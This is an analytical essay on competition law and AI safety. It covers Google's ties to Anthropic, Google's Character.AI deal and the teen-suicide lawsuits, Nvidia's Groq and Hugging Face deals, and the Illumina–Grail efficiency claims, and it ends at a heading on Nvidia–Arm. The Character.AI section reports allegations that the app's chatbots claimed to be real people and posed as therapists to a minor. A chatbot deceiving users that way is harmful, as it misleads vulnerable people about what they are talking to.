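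Anthropic has more alternatives to Google for computing power now than it had in early 2025. According to capefearadvisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power and has a deal with the cloud company CoreWeave reported at $6.8 billion. It also leases Google-designed chips from a separate company that bought them, so Google's cloud is no longer the only way to get them. In early 2025, Amazon was the only other supplier on a scale comparable to Google's, and losing Google would probably have left Anthropic with less computing power for at least a year.

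Whether the sale would have harmed safety depends on what Anthropic would have given up. It might have cut safety research, or it might have continued that research and trained its next model later. Anthropic told the court that it needed capital to keep up in a "tight race at the AI frontier". Someone who thinks the race itself is the danger could read that as an argument for the sale.

The safety argument for a sale is that a lab should not depend on a rival, and Google builds its own frontier models. But Google's power over Anthropic comes mostly from contracts, not from its non-voting shares, so selling the shares would have removed little of it. A sale also would not have changed Anthropic's reliance on cloud companies' marketplaces, which brought in 48% of its revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023.

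Ending the cloud contract would have ended Anthropic's dependence on Google, but it would also have removed the main counterweight to Amazon. SpaceX is not a neutral replacement because it owns a rival AI developer, and it can cancel its contract with Anthropic on 90 days' notice.

Selling the shares alone would therefore probably have had little effect on safety, good or bad. A strict ban on collaboration would have mattered more, and in 2025 the loss of computing power was a more concrete prospect than any gain in independence.

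Three kinds of internal record could change that judgement. Google's negotiating papers could show whether it would have supplied the same chips to a lab it did not partly own. The FTC's staff saw signs of such a link between investment and supply at several companies, which they did not name. Anthropic's records of how it divided scarce computing power could show whether it cut back safety research or model training first. Correspondence between the two companies could show whether Google ever pressed Anthropic over a release or a safety test. The CMA saw no sign in 2024 that Anthropic deferred to Google, but Anthropic had not yet promised to spend $200 billion on Google's cloud.

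## Google's hiring of Character.AI's founders

In August 2024, three months before the DOJ asked a court to make Google sell its Anthropic shares, Google made a deal with another AI startup, Character.AI. The startup runs an app, which was popular with teenagers, on which people talk to chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities or invented companions. Character.AI's founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, returned to Google, where they had worked until 2021. The company kept the app and most of its staff.

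### What Google paid for

Google paid a reported $2.7 billion for a non-exclusive licence to Character.AI's language model, and hired the founders and several other key employees. It also gave up a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares, which it had received when it began supplying the startup with cloud computing in May 2023. These terms appear in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), an order from the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida in a lawsuit over a boy's death. *Google faces antitrust investigation over deal for AI-fueled chatbots* (Sisco, 2025) reports that existing investors were to be paid for their shares at a price that valued the company at $2.5 billion. So most of the money apparently went to shareholders rather than into the app.

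Class Law Group, a law firm that follows the lawsuits, says Google hired roughly 20% of Character.AI's workforce. AI News' *Character.AI Weighs Sale or New Funding Amid Legal and Cost Pressures* describes the remaining company as an employee-owned startup of 70 people. Microsoft, by contrast, had hired almost everyone at Inflection.

Shazeer co-led Google's Gemini models but stayed less than two years. He left for OpenAI in June 2026, according to *A Couple Elephants in the Character.AI Bankruptcy Room* (Siegler, 2026).

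### The Justice Department's inquiry

In May 2025 Sisco reported that the DOJ was examining whether Google had structured the deal to avoid a formal merger review. The inquiry was civil and at an early stage, and the DOJ had not accused Google of wrongdoing. Google replied that it had no ownership stake in Character.AI, which remained a separate company.

A non-exclusive licence and a set of job offers generally do not count as a purchase that companies must notify to the US authorities in advance. But under the notification rules, the authorities must disregard any device meant to avoid notification and look at the substance of the deal. Britain's CMA had already looked at the substance of a deal when it held that Inflection's team was an enterprise.

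The usual penalty for failing to notify is a fine of a little over $50,000 a day. A year of fines would total about $19 million, or 0.7% of what Google reportedly paid, so the fine alone would hardly discourage a deal of this size. The DOJ can also challenge a deal that needed no notification, but it must then prove harm to competition.

Neither the DOJ nor Google has announced an outcome, and the inquiry seems to have dropped out of public view. An inquiry into Nvidia's deal with the chip designer Groq has since raised the same question about avoiding review. A remedy in the Character.AI case would now have little to restore, because the company has stopped training its own foundation models and gone bankrupt, and Shazeer works for one of Google's main rivals.

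Nothing in the reporting suggests that the DOJ asked about the chatbots' safety. Google's duty to notify antitrust authorities of the deal did not depend on how the app treated children. Safety could have become relevant only as an aspect of product quality, if the DOJ had gone on to ask whether companion chatbots competed on how well they protected young users.

### Why a judge let the claims against Google proceed

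In October 2024, less than three months after the deal, Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its founders and Google over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III. He had died by suicide that February after using the app for ten months. Garcia alleged that the app did not check users' ages, that its characters insisted they were real people, and that some posed as licensed therapists. Until about the time of the deal, the app was rated as suitable for children aged 12 and over.

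Google asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the claims against it, arguing that it had neither made nor distributed the app. She refused in May 2025, the day before the news of the DOJ inquiry. At that stage she had to accept Garcia's factual claims as true, so her order decided only whether those facts, if proved, could make Google liable.

Conway accepted two theories. Under the first, a component's maker can be liable for a finished product if it takes a substantial part in building the component into the product, and doing so makes the product defective and causes harm. Garcia alleged that Shazeer and De Freitas first built the underlying model at Google, where they had worked on the conversational model LaMDA. Conway said Google would not be liable under this theory merely because Character.AI used technology similar to what Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that Google had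 contributed intellectual property, as well as computing power that the app could not have existed without.

The other theory was that Google had aided and abetted Character.AI's wrongdoing, which requires actual knowledge of the wrong and substantial help in committing it. Garcia relied on Google's own research to show knowledge. She alleged that Google had refused to release LaMDA to the public in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies, and that its employees had warned that users might read too much meaning into a chatbot's words. Conway pointed to Google's cloud services as substantial help, noting that Google had tailored them to Character.AI's needs and contrasting them with a social media platform open to anyone.

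Goldman cautioned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that later evidence might have overturned the finding on knowledge, because Google or Character.AI could have fixed the problems after 2021 or reasonably believed that they had. In Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, a Google spokesperson said that the two companies were "entirely separate" and that Google had not designed or managed any part of the app.

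Both theories rest on what Google did before August 2024. The deal itself was relevant to whether a Florida court had jurisdiction over the founders, who did not live there. Garcia alleged that they had set up the company to get around Google's safety rules and had then returned to Google, leaving "a shell of a company". Conway thought those allegations could conceivably justify treating the founders and the company as one. She gave Garcia time to gather evidence and let the founders raise their objection to jurisdiction again later.

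### Settlements and limits on minors

The case never reached trial, so no court decided whether Google had supplied a defective component or knew of the danger. In January 2026 the companies disclosed settlements in five cases from Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas, according to OpenClassActions' *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits*. The terms are confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much of the settlement Google paid, which would have given some indication of how seriously it took the risk of losing.

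Character.AI had by then restricted its younger users. In October 2025 it announced that it would stop minors from chatting with its characters (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). The restriction covered only open-ended chat, though some accounts called it a ban on minors. In a lawsuit against the company, the Kentucky Attorney General objected that under-18s could still use other features, including Stories, which let them set up scenarios between characters. The complaint alleges that some of these stories were explicit.

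### What the FTC asked companion chatbot companies

In September 2025 the FTC opened its own inquiry into companion chatbots, using the same section 6(b) power as in its partnership study. It sent orders to seven companies, including Character.AI and Google's parent, Alphabet (Lennett, 2025, *FTC Opens Inquiry Into AI Chatbots and Their Impact on Children*). This inquiry concerned consumer protection, and its questions were very different from those in a merger review.

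| Subject | What a merger review usually asks | What the FTC asked in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | How many customers each firm has, and where they would go if it raised prices | How long users of each age group spend on the product per day and month |
| The product | Which rival products customers see as alternatives | Who developed the model, and how the company tested it before release |
| Harm | Higher prices, lower quality or less innovation | Negative effects on users, and sexual content in conversations with minors |
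| Internal decisions | Why the firms made the deal, and what managers wrote about rivals | Which protections the company considered and rejected, and why |
| People | Who can influence the target's commercial policy | Who approved each release, and how many staff work on trust and safety |

The right-hand column comes from the FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025).

The two kinds of inquiry overlap more than they appear to in the table. The FTC asked each company for any design choices it had made for its characters to compete with other providers, and a merger authority would want the same documents. Competition law usually presumes that rivalry makes products safer, but a companion app may win users by being more affectionate, more available or more willing to talk about sex. If the documents showed rivals copying the features that most encourage compulsive use, the loss of a competitor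 would look less harmful to young users than that presumption implies.

Most of the questions covered the period from January 2022, so Character.AI's answers should span its launch, the Google deal and the year that followed. The answers could show whether testing got worse after the founders left. But the FTC asked how many people worked on safety without asking how many had moved to Google, and its questions about ownership would not have covered a licence combined with job offers. The staff would have to infer the deal's effect from answers to questions on other subjects.

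### Whether the deal split responsibility

After August 2024, the people who had designed Character.AI worked for Google, while a smaller company ran the app. An ordinary takeover would have kept the designers and the app under one owner. If Google had absorbed Character.AI, it would have inherited injured users' claims along with the company's other debts. If it had kept Character.AI as a subsidiary, only the subsidiary would normally have been liable for those claims, but Google would have decided how the app treated children. Google had refused to release a similar chatbot on safety grounds, so it might well have restricted this one sooner.

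US courts can hold a buyer liable for the seller's past conduct when a purchase of assets was in effect a merger. They usually look for a seller that has stopped doing business and for owners who keep a stake in the combined firm. Character.AI stayed in business and its investors took cash, so a family would have had trouble using that rule against Google.

This form of deal also affects incentives before a deal takes place. Injuries take time to appear and longer to lead to lawsuits. If founders and investors expect a large company to pay for the team and technology but leave the product behind, they have less reason to spend money preventing harm that will surface after they have gone.

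However, there is a good case against blaming the deal. Sewell Setzer used the app only while the founders were in charge, so their departure can't have contributed to his death. Siegler, who calls the deal a complete failure, concedes that the problems came first, though he thinks losing the founders can't have helped the company deal with them. New management introduced the limits on minors under pressure from lawsuits and regulators, but the founders had not introduced them.

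Character.AI might also have fared no better on its own. It spent $13.8 million a month on computing in 2024, according to 404 Media figures repeated in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). At that rate, the $150 million from its main 2023 funding round would have lasted 11 months. Its revenue never passed $5.3 million a month. Short of money without Google, the company might have pushed even harder to keep young users talking.

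Google was also sued and settled alongside the founders, so the buyer in such a deal can't count on avoiding liability claims. But the claims got that far because Google had employed the founders, developed the earlier model and supplied the computing power. A buyer with no earlier ties to the startup would have been much harder to sue. Oddly, then, a buyer's exposure depends on its history with the startup and hardly at all on what it takes from it.

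Disney may be such a buyer. In September 2026 it hired Character.AI's chief executive, Karandeep Anand, who brought much of the technical team with him, according to Siegler. CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026) reported that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy the following month and that Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a non-exclusive licence to its intellectual property. For the second time in just over two years, a large company had hired the startup's leaders and arranged to license its technology without taking over the app. Disney did not build the chatbots that the families sued over, so neither of Conway's theories fits it well.

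The bankruptcy makes the split more serious for anyone with a claim the settlements did not cover. Bankruptcy normally halts lawsuits against a company and leaves injured users to share what remains with other creditors. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* put the company's debts at more than $50 million. Claimants probably cannot recover the money Google paid to investors in 2024.

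The deal probably did not cause the harms described in the lawsuits, and there is little public evidence on whether it made the app more dangerous. Its clearer effect was to leave responsibility for the app with a company that lacked the resources to bear it. Merger control could have prevented that only as a by-product of protecting competition.

The bankruptcy court has received safety requests that no competition authority is known to have considered. On 14 October 2026, a group of states asked that any sale of the company or its assets include protections for children (Nguyen, 2026, *Attorney General Rayfield Takes Action to Protect Kids and Consumers in Character.AI*). The DOJ's bankruptcy office wanted an independent privacy expert to advise the court. It noted that the app still had 12 million monthly users, who typically spent two hours a day on it (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy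 concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*). In late November, 42 state attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chat histories (TechSpot, 2026, *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*). Officials said the histories included explicit conversations with children.

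## Nvidia's deals with Groq and Hugging Face

On 24 December 2025 Nvidia, which sells most of the chips that train and run AI models, licensed technology from the chip designer Groq and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, its president, Sunny Madra, and other staff. The deal resembled Google's with Character.AI but was much larger. Eight months later Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website where developers share AI models, in an ordinary takeover.

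The DOJ was examining both deals as of the latest reports, in September and October 2026. The Groq inquiry is about whether Nvidia should have submitted the deal for merger review. Merger law plainly covers the Hugging Face takeover, so the DOJ can directly examine that deal's effect on competition.

### What Nvidia got from Groq

Groq designs chips for inference, which means running a trained model. Nvidia faces more competition in inference than in training. In a March letter to Nvidia, US senators Warren and Blumenthal (2026) put the company's share of high-end data-centre graphics chips at about 90% and called Groq an emerging threat because its specialised chips use less energy. According to the letter, OpenAI had been considering Groq's chips, but the talks ended after Nvidia's deal with Groq, and OpenAI later agreed to buy inference capacity from Nvidia. By mid-March, Nvidia had announced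 a processor that uses Groq's technology.

The senators gave the price as $20 billion, while Reuters' *DOJ probes Nvidia’s licensing deal with AI startup Groq, NYT reports* (2026) gives $17 billion. Investors had valued Groq at $6.9 billion three months before the deal. Nvidia paid well over twice that for a licence that other companies can also buy, which suggests that it was really paying for the team.

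### Why avoidance is hard to prove

The DOJ opened its inquiry shortly after the announcement and has sent Nvidia a formal request for information, according to Reuters. It wants to know whether Nvidia chose this form of deal to avoid antitrust scrutiny. PYMNTS reported that the DOJ had reached no conclusion by September.

Companies must notify the US authorities of most deals worth more than $133.9 million, according to Torys' *US antitrust regulators concerned with “acqui-hiring” in the tech sector* (2026). This duty applies to purchases of shares or assets, but a non-exclusive licence leaves the technology with its owner, and employees are not assets that a company can sell. Groq still exists, and its former engineers are free to leave Nvidia. Stanciuc (2026) observes in *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* that, on paper, the licence and the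 hiring look like two normal business decisions.

The DOJ's best tool is the anti-avoidance rule that also applied to Google's deal with Character.AI. The rule covers only devices used "for the purpose of avoiding the obligation to comply", so the DOJ would have to show why Nvidia chose a licence as well as what the licence achieved.

Motive is probably harder to show. Nvidia could say that it wanted the technology quickly and had no use for the rest of Groq's business. Speed is a legitimate commercial reason, but avoiding merger review is one of the main ways to save time, so an internal email about speed could support either side. The CMA did not have this problem with Microsoft and Inflection, because the UK test depends on what the buyer obtained, not on why it structured the deal that way.

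Winning in court might not achieve much for the government either. A full year of fines at the usual rate would come to roughly 0.1% of the deal's price. Stanciuc thinks the DOJ is unlikely to force Nvidia to unwind the deal. To do that, it would have to prove harm to competition. The end of OpenAI's talks with Groq would be useful evidence of that harm. Even with that proof, no court could order the engineers to return to Groq.

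Officials are also asking whether Nvidia offered customers more chips if they also bought its networking equipment and Groq processors, according to 鲍 in *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事*. A case about this later conduct might be easier, since it would not depend on whether the Groq deal was really a merger.

Nothing reported about the inquiry concerns AI safety, and the duty to notify does not depend on safety. Any effect of the deal on safety would be indirect. If the deal raised the price of inference, it would cost more to run a model for any purpose, including cyberattacks, but it would also cost more to check a model's answers for dangerous content with a second model, as many AI services do.

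### US policy on acqui-hires in 2026

In January, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said the agency was "beginning to examine these acqui-hires", according to Bloomberg's *US Is Scrutinizing Big Tech Talent Acquisitions, FTC Chief Says* (2026). WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026) reports that he said no single rule could define when companies must report an acqui-hire, but that the FTC might issue guidance. Another commissioner, Mark Meador, worried that companies hire talented people to keep them away from rivals, which he called "buy and kill, but for ultra-skilled labor".

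In February Warren, Wyden and Blumenthal (2026) asked the FTC and the DOJ to block or reverse any of these deals that broke antitrust law. One of their examples was Scale AI, which prepares training data. Meta paid more than $14 billion for 49% of the company and hired its chief executive. Google, Scale's largest customer, and many others then left because they saw Scale as part of a competitor. A deal can evidently ruin a company's position as a neutral supplier even if the buyer takes only a minority stake.

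In their March letter about Groq, the senators asked Nvidia why it had not bought the company, what percentage of Groq's staff it had hired, and whether other companies could still license the chip designs. These questions help determine whether the deal was a merger in substance. The senators were worried about prices, innovation and competition with China, and did not ask about the safety of AI systems in either letter.

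By June the FTC had become better at discovering such deals before they closed, Ferguson told MLex (2026), but it was still studying whether its powers were sufficient. It had asked about acqui-hires in a public consultation on merger notifications. The notification rules were already unsettled because a federal court had struck down an expanded version earlier in the year, according to Goodwin's *Antitrust & Competition Technology 1H 2026 Update* (2026). Ferguson told companies to stop looking for "clever ways to get around the antitrust laws" and promised not to hold up lawful deals.

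By mid-2026, the agencies were therefore paying more attention to acqui-hires but had not changed the rules. Their public statements cover lost competitors and scarce talent, but not who looks after a product when its developers leave, which was the main safety problem at Character.AI.

### Hugging Face as a distribution point

Hugging Face hosts open models, whose weights anyone can download and run. In its announcement of 3 September, NVIDIA said that more than 18 million people use the site to share more than 3 million models and 500,000 datasets. The purchase price is $12.93 billion, with about $11.9 billion going to shareholders and up to $1 billion to employees who stay, according to Fox Business's *Nvidia to buy AI platform Hugging Face for nearly $13B*.

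DOJ officials want to know whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia "capture a fundamental distribution point for AI" and use it to hurt rivals, according to *DOJ looks into Nvidia’s $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026). By 29 October, the DOJ had not publicly made a "second request", the demand for documents that begins an in-depth US merger review, according to *輝達百億美元併購Hugging Face 美國司法部審查影響AI競爭* (方, 2026). Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

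A developer who wants an open model usually looks for it on Hugging Face, and much of the software for running such models downloads them from there by default. The foreclosure concern is that Nvidia could use that position to favour its own chips. Axios' *Nvidia aims to broaden its AI dominance with Hugging Face deal* (2026) describes the company as using its wealth to "tighten its grip on the software and development tools" behind AI.

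Nvidia has promised that Hugging Face will stay open to every model builder, support other companies' chips and clouds, and not require anyone to use Nvidia's hardware. It made similar promises when it tried to buy the chip designer Arm, a deal it abandoned in 2022. An analyst at the research firm Omdia told CIO Dive that keeping the site open is in Nvidia's own interest. That seems right, at least for popular models, because people need chips to run them and Nvidia sells most of those chips, so shutting those models out would cost it sales.

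But Nvidia could keep the site open and still use it to favor its own chips. For example, the site might run a model on Nvidia hardware unless the user chose something else, or list versions for AMD's chips further down the page. The announcement does not mention search rankings, default settings or data about users. A blog post is also not legally binding in the way that a court-approved settlement with the DOJ would be.

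In late 2025, Hugging Face reportedly turned down a $500 million investment from Nvidia because it did not want a dominant investor influencing its decisions (TechRepublic, *Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face Bet*).

### What the site does for safety

A site that distributes models can also make them safer, or at least make dangerous ones harder to find. Hugging Face has four main ways to do this, and a chipmaker's ownership would affect each differently. The assessment below is analysis, not a finding by any authority.

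**Scanning for malicious files.** Some older model formats can run hidden code when a user opens the file, so a download can infect a computer. Hugging Face scans uploads and promotes a safer format that stores only data. Even so, in 2024 the security company JFrog reported finding about 100 malicious models on the site. Nvidia would probably improve this work, because it has more money and security engineers than Hugging Face, and infected downloads would hurt its own customers.

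**Documentation.** Most models come with a "model card", on which the maker describes the training data, intended uses and known weaknesses, but many cards leave out a lot. Nvidia could pay for independent tests and add the results. If a basic test cost $10 of computing per model, testing all 3 million would cost $30 million, less than 0.3% of the purchase price. Serious tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons cost far more, so the site would have to reserve them for the most capable models. However, Nvidia calls itself the largest contributor of open models and data to the site, so it would be grading its own work alongside its competitors'.

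Hugging Face forbids malware and sexual material involving children, among other things, but it has not generally required proof that a model is safe before release. People have posted many versions of open models with the safety training deliberately removed. A stricter rule against these would protect people who never use the site, but Nvidia would lose some chip sales, which gives it a reason to keep the rules loose. But Nvidia is large enough to have more to lose from a scandal than a startup does, and it depends on the US government for export licences.

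In 2022 Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from a notoriously hateful message board. Removing a model does not delete copies that people have already downloaded, so it needs to be quick.

Nvidia's ownership of Hugging Face could slow the removal of a dangerous model made by a competitor. Suppose a rival publishes an open model that runs best on AMD's chips, and outside testers find that it gives useful help with making a pathogen. Removing it would protect the public but also take a competitor's product off the main distribution site. Nvidia might hesitate for fear of an antitrust complaint, especially if it had promised the DOJ to treat all model builders equally. A settlement could avoid this by allowing removal on published safety grounds, provided that the same rules applied to Nvidia's own models and someone outside its chip business made the decision.

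The purchase would probably help the site protect its users from malware. The purchase's effect on large-scale risk is less certain and probably small, because anyone determined to share a dangerous model can post it elsewhere.

No competition authority is publicly known to have asked about any of these functions. Nvidia itself said briefly that its engineering could improve the site's "safety" and "model evaluation". The Washington Examiner's headline, *Nvidia buys Hugging Face for $13 billion despite OpenAI hacking*, mentions a security matter, but reported accounts of the DOJ's questions do not.

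Antitrust law gives the DOJ little reason to ask about safety in Nvidia's deal with Hugging Face. The DOJ could treat malware scanning as part of the site's quality, but Nvidia does not run a major rival site, so the deal would not remove a competitor that pushes Hugging Face to scan more carefully. The danger a model poses to people who never visit the site is even less relevant to the legal test.

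### The "Super Intelligence" remark

The DOJ declined to comment on the Hugging Face inquiry, but said it "will continue to prioritize advancement of Super Intelligence". Stan explains that "Super Intelligence" is the White House's term for AI. This was an unusual statement for an antitrust enforcer to make about a company under investigation, though it may have been just a line from the press office. The wider investigation of Nvidia began under President Biden and continued under President Trump, and 鲍 reports no sign that Trump is directly involved.

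The remark does not change the legal test. Under *Philadelphia National Bank*, a judge could not excuse an anticompetitive merger because it would speed up AI. But the DOJ chooses which deals to challenge and which settlements to accept, and courts rarely review a decision not to sue. So an aim that is not part of the Clayton Act can still influence which deals go ahead. This applies to the FTC too, since a Supreme Court decision has left it as beholden to the White House as the DOJ, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Defends Overlapping Antitrust Authorities*.

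This aim could push the DOJ either way. Officials who want faster AI progress might leave Nvidia alone because most labs depend on its chips. They might also want to keep Hugging Face neutral so that other chipmakers can compete. Meador took a similar view of acqui-hires when he linked startups' access to talent with "winning the AI race in the right way", as Proskauer reports.

Officials have thus been willing to mention AI progress and competition with other countries alongside antitrust enforcement. They have been less receptive to safety arguments, judging by Ferguson's suspicion of the labs' request for an antitrust exemption.

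The DOJ could use the same discretion to address safety without a new statute. For example, it could require that any promise of equal treatment on Hugging Face still allow the platform to remove dangerous models. The DOJ has not said it would do this, and a later administration could drop such a policy just as easily.

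## Claims about lives saved and national security in Illumina–Grail and Nvidia–Arm

Illumina told a competition authority that its purchase of Grail would save lives, and said how many. No company in the AI cases described so far is publicly known to have made such a claim to an authority. Around the time of the Grail deal, a British minister cited national security when intervening in Nvidia's attempt to buy the chip designer Arm. In both deals, the supplier's customers had few alternatives to it. Many AI labs likewise have few alternatives to the companies that sell them chips and computing power.

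### The lives-saved estimate

Illumina is the dominant maker of machines that read DNA. It founded Grail, gave up most of its ownership in 2017, and agreed in September 2020 to buy the company back for about $8 billion. Grail designed its blood test, Galleri, to find many kinds of cancer before a patient has symptoms. Several other companies were developing similar tests, all of which needed Illumina's machines. The FTC feared that Illumina would charge those companies more, provide slower repairs, or delay their access to new technology.

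Illumina completed its purchase of Grail in August 2021 while US and EU authorities were still reviewing it. An FTC judge dismissed the American case in 2022 without ruling on the deal's claimed benefits. In March 2023, the commissioners voted 4–0 to reverse that decision and ordered Illumina to give up Grail.

Illumina and GRAIL's *Respondents' Post-Trial Brief* has a section headed "The Reunion of Illumina and GRAIL Will Save Lives". The companies argued that Illumina's experience with regulators and insurers would make Galleri widely available a year sooner. Their economist, Dennis Carlton, estimated that the extra year would save between 7,429 and 10,441 lives, which the companies valued at $37 billion or more.

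The estimate depends on how many lives a year of earlier use would save and how much earlier the test would arrive. Carlton worked out only the first. The FTC's full opinion, attached to Illumina and GRAIL's *Petition for Review* (2023), records his admission that he had not assessed whether Illumina could speed up approval. He took the one-year figure from Illumina, where an executive had testified that the deal would move the test's availability "meaningfully forward by a year". The same method would give roughly 620 to 870 lives if the real gain were one month, and none if Grail could have moved just as fast alone.

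### Why the FTC rejected the claim

The commissioners agreed that a claim about saving lives "requires a close look" but held it to the same conditions as any other efficiency claim.

The companies could not say which regulatory steps would come sooner with the merger, or by how much. Grail's former chief executive offered his "earnest judgment that it will help". The companies also had not subtracted the loss from taking Illumina's staff off their existing work. They replied that they had been unable to plan properly because they had to run the two businesses separately during the review. The FTC answered that they had put themselves in that position.

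The FTC also doubted that Grail needed the merger. Grail had already persuaded the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to designate Galleri a "breakthrough device", and had negotiated a 140,000-person trial with Britain's National Health Service. Illumina had won the strictest type of FDA approval for only one test based on DNA sequencing, and another company had sponsored the clinical study behind it. Grail could hire consultants, or Illumina's own people, as it had done before. It also stood to make a lot of money from Galleri, which gave it a strong incentive to move quickly.

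Lastly, the companies had not shown that the benefits would reach customers. Galleri had no commercial rival at the time, so the FTC saw no competitive pressure on the merged firm to pass on its savings. The FTC also refused to count faster expansion abroad, because benefits in other countries cannot make up for lost competition in the American market.

The FTC's opinion cites a competing estimate by Fiona Scott Morton, the economist who testified for the agency's staff. She calculated that competition could save about 27,000 more lives than Illumina's claimed one-year head start would. Her estimate assumed that rivals would reach as many patients as Galleri and that an innovative test would raise the cancer detection rate by 10%. These assumptions look no better supported than Illumina's claim of a one-year head start. The FTC did not have to test them as strictly, because the merging companies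 had the burden of proving their claimed benefits. But there is reason to be wary of both estimates when judging which outcome would save more lives.

ICLE, a research centre that often criticises antitrust enforcement, argued in a brief to the appeals court that the FTC had wrongly discounted both the general likelihood that vertical mergers produce efficiencies and the specific evidence that this one would. The general argument has some merit, since vertical mergers can cut costs that contracts don't. But the specific evidence for the lives-saved claim was mostly the opinion of executives who wanted the deal.

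Both estimates also assumed that Galleri prevents deaths, which nobody has yet shown. ABC News' *Grail's cancer blood test faces high-stakes FDA review* (2026) reports that the British trial did not show a statistically significant fall in late-stage cancers, its main goal, and was not designed to measure deaths. But the University of Exeter's *Screening with a multi-cancer blood test reduced the most advanced cancers* reports that stage 4 cancers, a secondary measure, fell by more than 20%.

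Grail applied for full FDA approval in January 2026. That September an advisory panel voted 10–0 that the test was safe but only 6–4 that it was effective, according to GRAIL's *FDA Panel Backs Galleri Multi-Cancer Early Detection Test* (2026). The FDA does not seem to have made its final decision yet.

The long wait does not show whether Illumina could have saved a year. Illumina owned Grail for nearly two-thirds of the time between the purchase and the application but had to run it separately, so nobody saw what full integration would have achieved.

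### What the appeals court upheld and sent back

In December 2023 the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit held, on the companies' appeal, that substantial evidence supported the FTC's finding that the deal was likely to harm competition. It held the same of the FTC's finding that the companies had shown no efficiencies that could rebut this, so the lives-saved claim failed a second time.

Illumina did better with its "Open Offer", a promise of 12-year supply contracts that would give Grail's American rivals access to Illumina's products and services on the same terms as Grail. The FTC had required the companies to show that this promise would restore competition to its earlier level. The court thought this standard was too strict, and that the offer only had to reduce the harm enough that the merger was no longer likely to lessen competition substantially. It set aside the FTC's order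 and sent the case back for the agency to reconsider the offer.

The FTC never had to, because Illumina announced two days later that it would give up Grail. It found no buyer and spun Grail off on 24 June 2024. Illumina distributed 85.5% of Grail's shares to its own shareholders and kept the rest (Rani, 2024, *Illumina announces completion of Grail spin-off*).

The ruling could help a cloud provider that wants to buy a lab and promises rival labs fair access to its chips, because a court may weigh that promise when deciding whether the merger is lawful. But the FTC's practical objections to the Open Offer would still apply, because a cloud provider could favour its own lab in much the same ways that Illumina could have favoured Grail. If a repair came a week late, an auditor would have to work out whether Illumina had delayed it on purpose. Illumina also promised rivals prompt information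 only about finished products, so it could have told Grail about new machines while they were still in development.

This part of the ruling would not help companies that promise to test models more carefully, because that promise would not reduce the harm to competition.

### A safety-testing claim under the same conditions

Suppose a cloud provider wants to buy a frontier lab and tells the FTC that the purchase would make the lab's models safer. The lab's testers often wait for computing power, and the provider promises them five times as much. The provider says that flaws the lab misses before release now cause 20 serious incidents a year, and predicts that the extra testing would prevent five of them.

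The FTC would want to know where the figure of a quarter came from. If an executive had supplied it, the claim would probably fail as Illumina's did. Better evidence would include the lab's records of tests it had shortened for lack of machines, and of how many more flaws it found when it had plenty. An outside body could check those records, and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government organisation that tests frontier models, would be an obvious choice. The provider would also have to subtract the benefits lost by taking the machines away from other uses. This kind of proof is mostly unavailable for large-scale risk, because labs have no history of catastrophes from which to estimate how many better testing would prevent.

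Even with good evidence, the provider would have to explain why it could not rent the lab more machines. Many cloud providers and labs already work together, so they could document the effects of joint testing much better than Illumina and Grail could document theirs. But the same documents would show that the companies had tested together without a merger. The claim would be stronger if it concerned something a contract could not achieve. For example, a lab might refuse to let any outside company examine its unreleased models but allow a parent company to do so. The FTC would then ask whether a stricter confidentiality agreement would solve the problem.

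The FTC expected Grail to speed up on its own because doing so would be very profitable. This part of its reasoning applies less well here, because neither the lab nor the provider would earn much by protecting strangers from misuse, and the purchase would not change that.

The benefit would also have to reach customers. A hospital that rents a safer model clearly benefits, but the FTC might exclude benefits to people who never use the model, as it did with benefits to Galleri's foreign patients. If the merger weakened rival labs, even the hospital might later lose its benefit, because it would have fewer labs to switch to if the merged company cut its testing budget.

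The claim would probably fail even if the five prevented incidents a year were real, because the provider could rent out the machines instead.

### The EU's lack of power over the deal

The European Commission also blocked Illumina's purchase of Grail, in September 2022. Grail had no sales in Europe, and the deal was too small for review under EU law or any member state's law. The Commission had therefore invited countries to refer the deal to it under Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation. France, Greece, Belgium, Norway, Iceland and the Netherlands did so, according to Agence Europe's *Illumina/Grail merger, EU General Court rules for first time*. The General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, approved this use of Article 22 in July 2022.

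The EU's Court of Justice overturned that ruling on 3 September 2024. It held that a country with its own merger thresholds cannot refer a deal that falls below them (Willkie Farr & Gallagher, *Top EU Court Annuls European Commission Block of Illumina/Grail Acquisition*, 2024). The court based this on the wording, history, context and purpose of Article 22. It found that lawmakers meant the article to help countries that had no merger law, and later to let the Commission handle deals that several countries would otherwise review separately, but not to catch deals that fell below every country's thresholds.

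Three days later the Commission withdrew its ban on the deal, its order to undo the purchase and a €432 million fine for completing it too early, according to Norton Rose Fulbright. Illumina had already separated from Grail ten weeks before the judgment.

The judgment also ended the Commission's attempt to review Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's staff. Some countries can call in deals for review even when they fall below the usual thresholds, and the Commission is likely to rely on those countries for referrals, according to JD Supra's *Illumina/Grail*. Italy used such a power in 2024 to refer Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software shares AI chips among users. The Commission cleared the deal that December.

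### National security in Nvidia's bid for Arm

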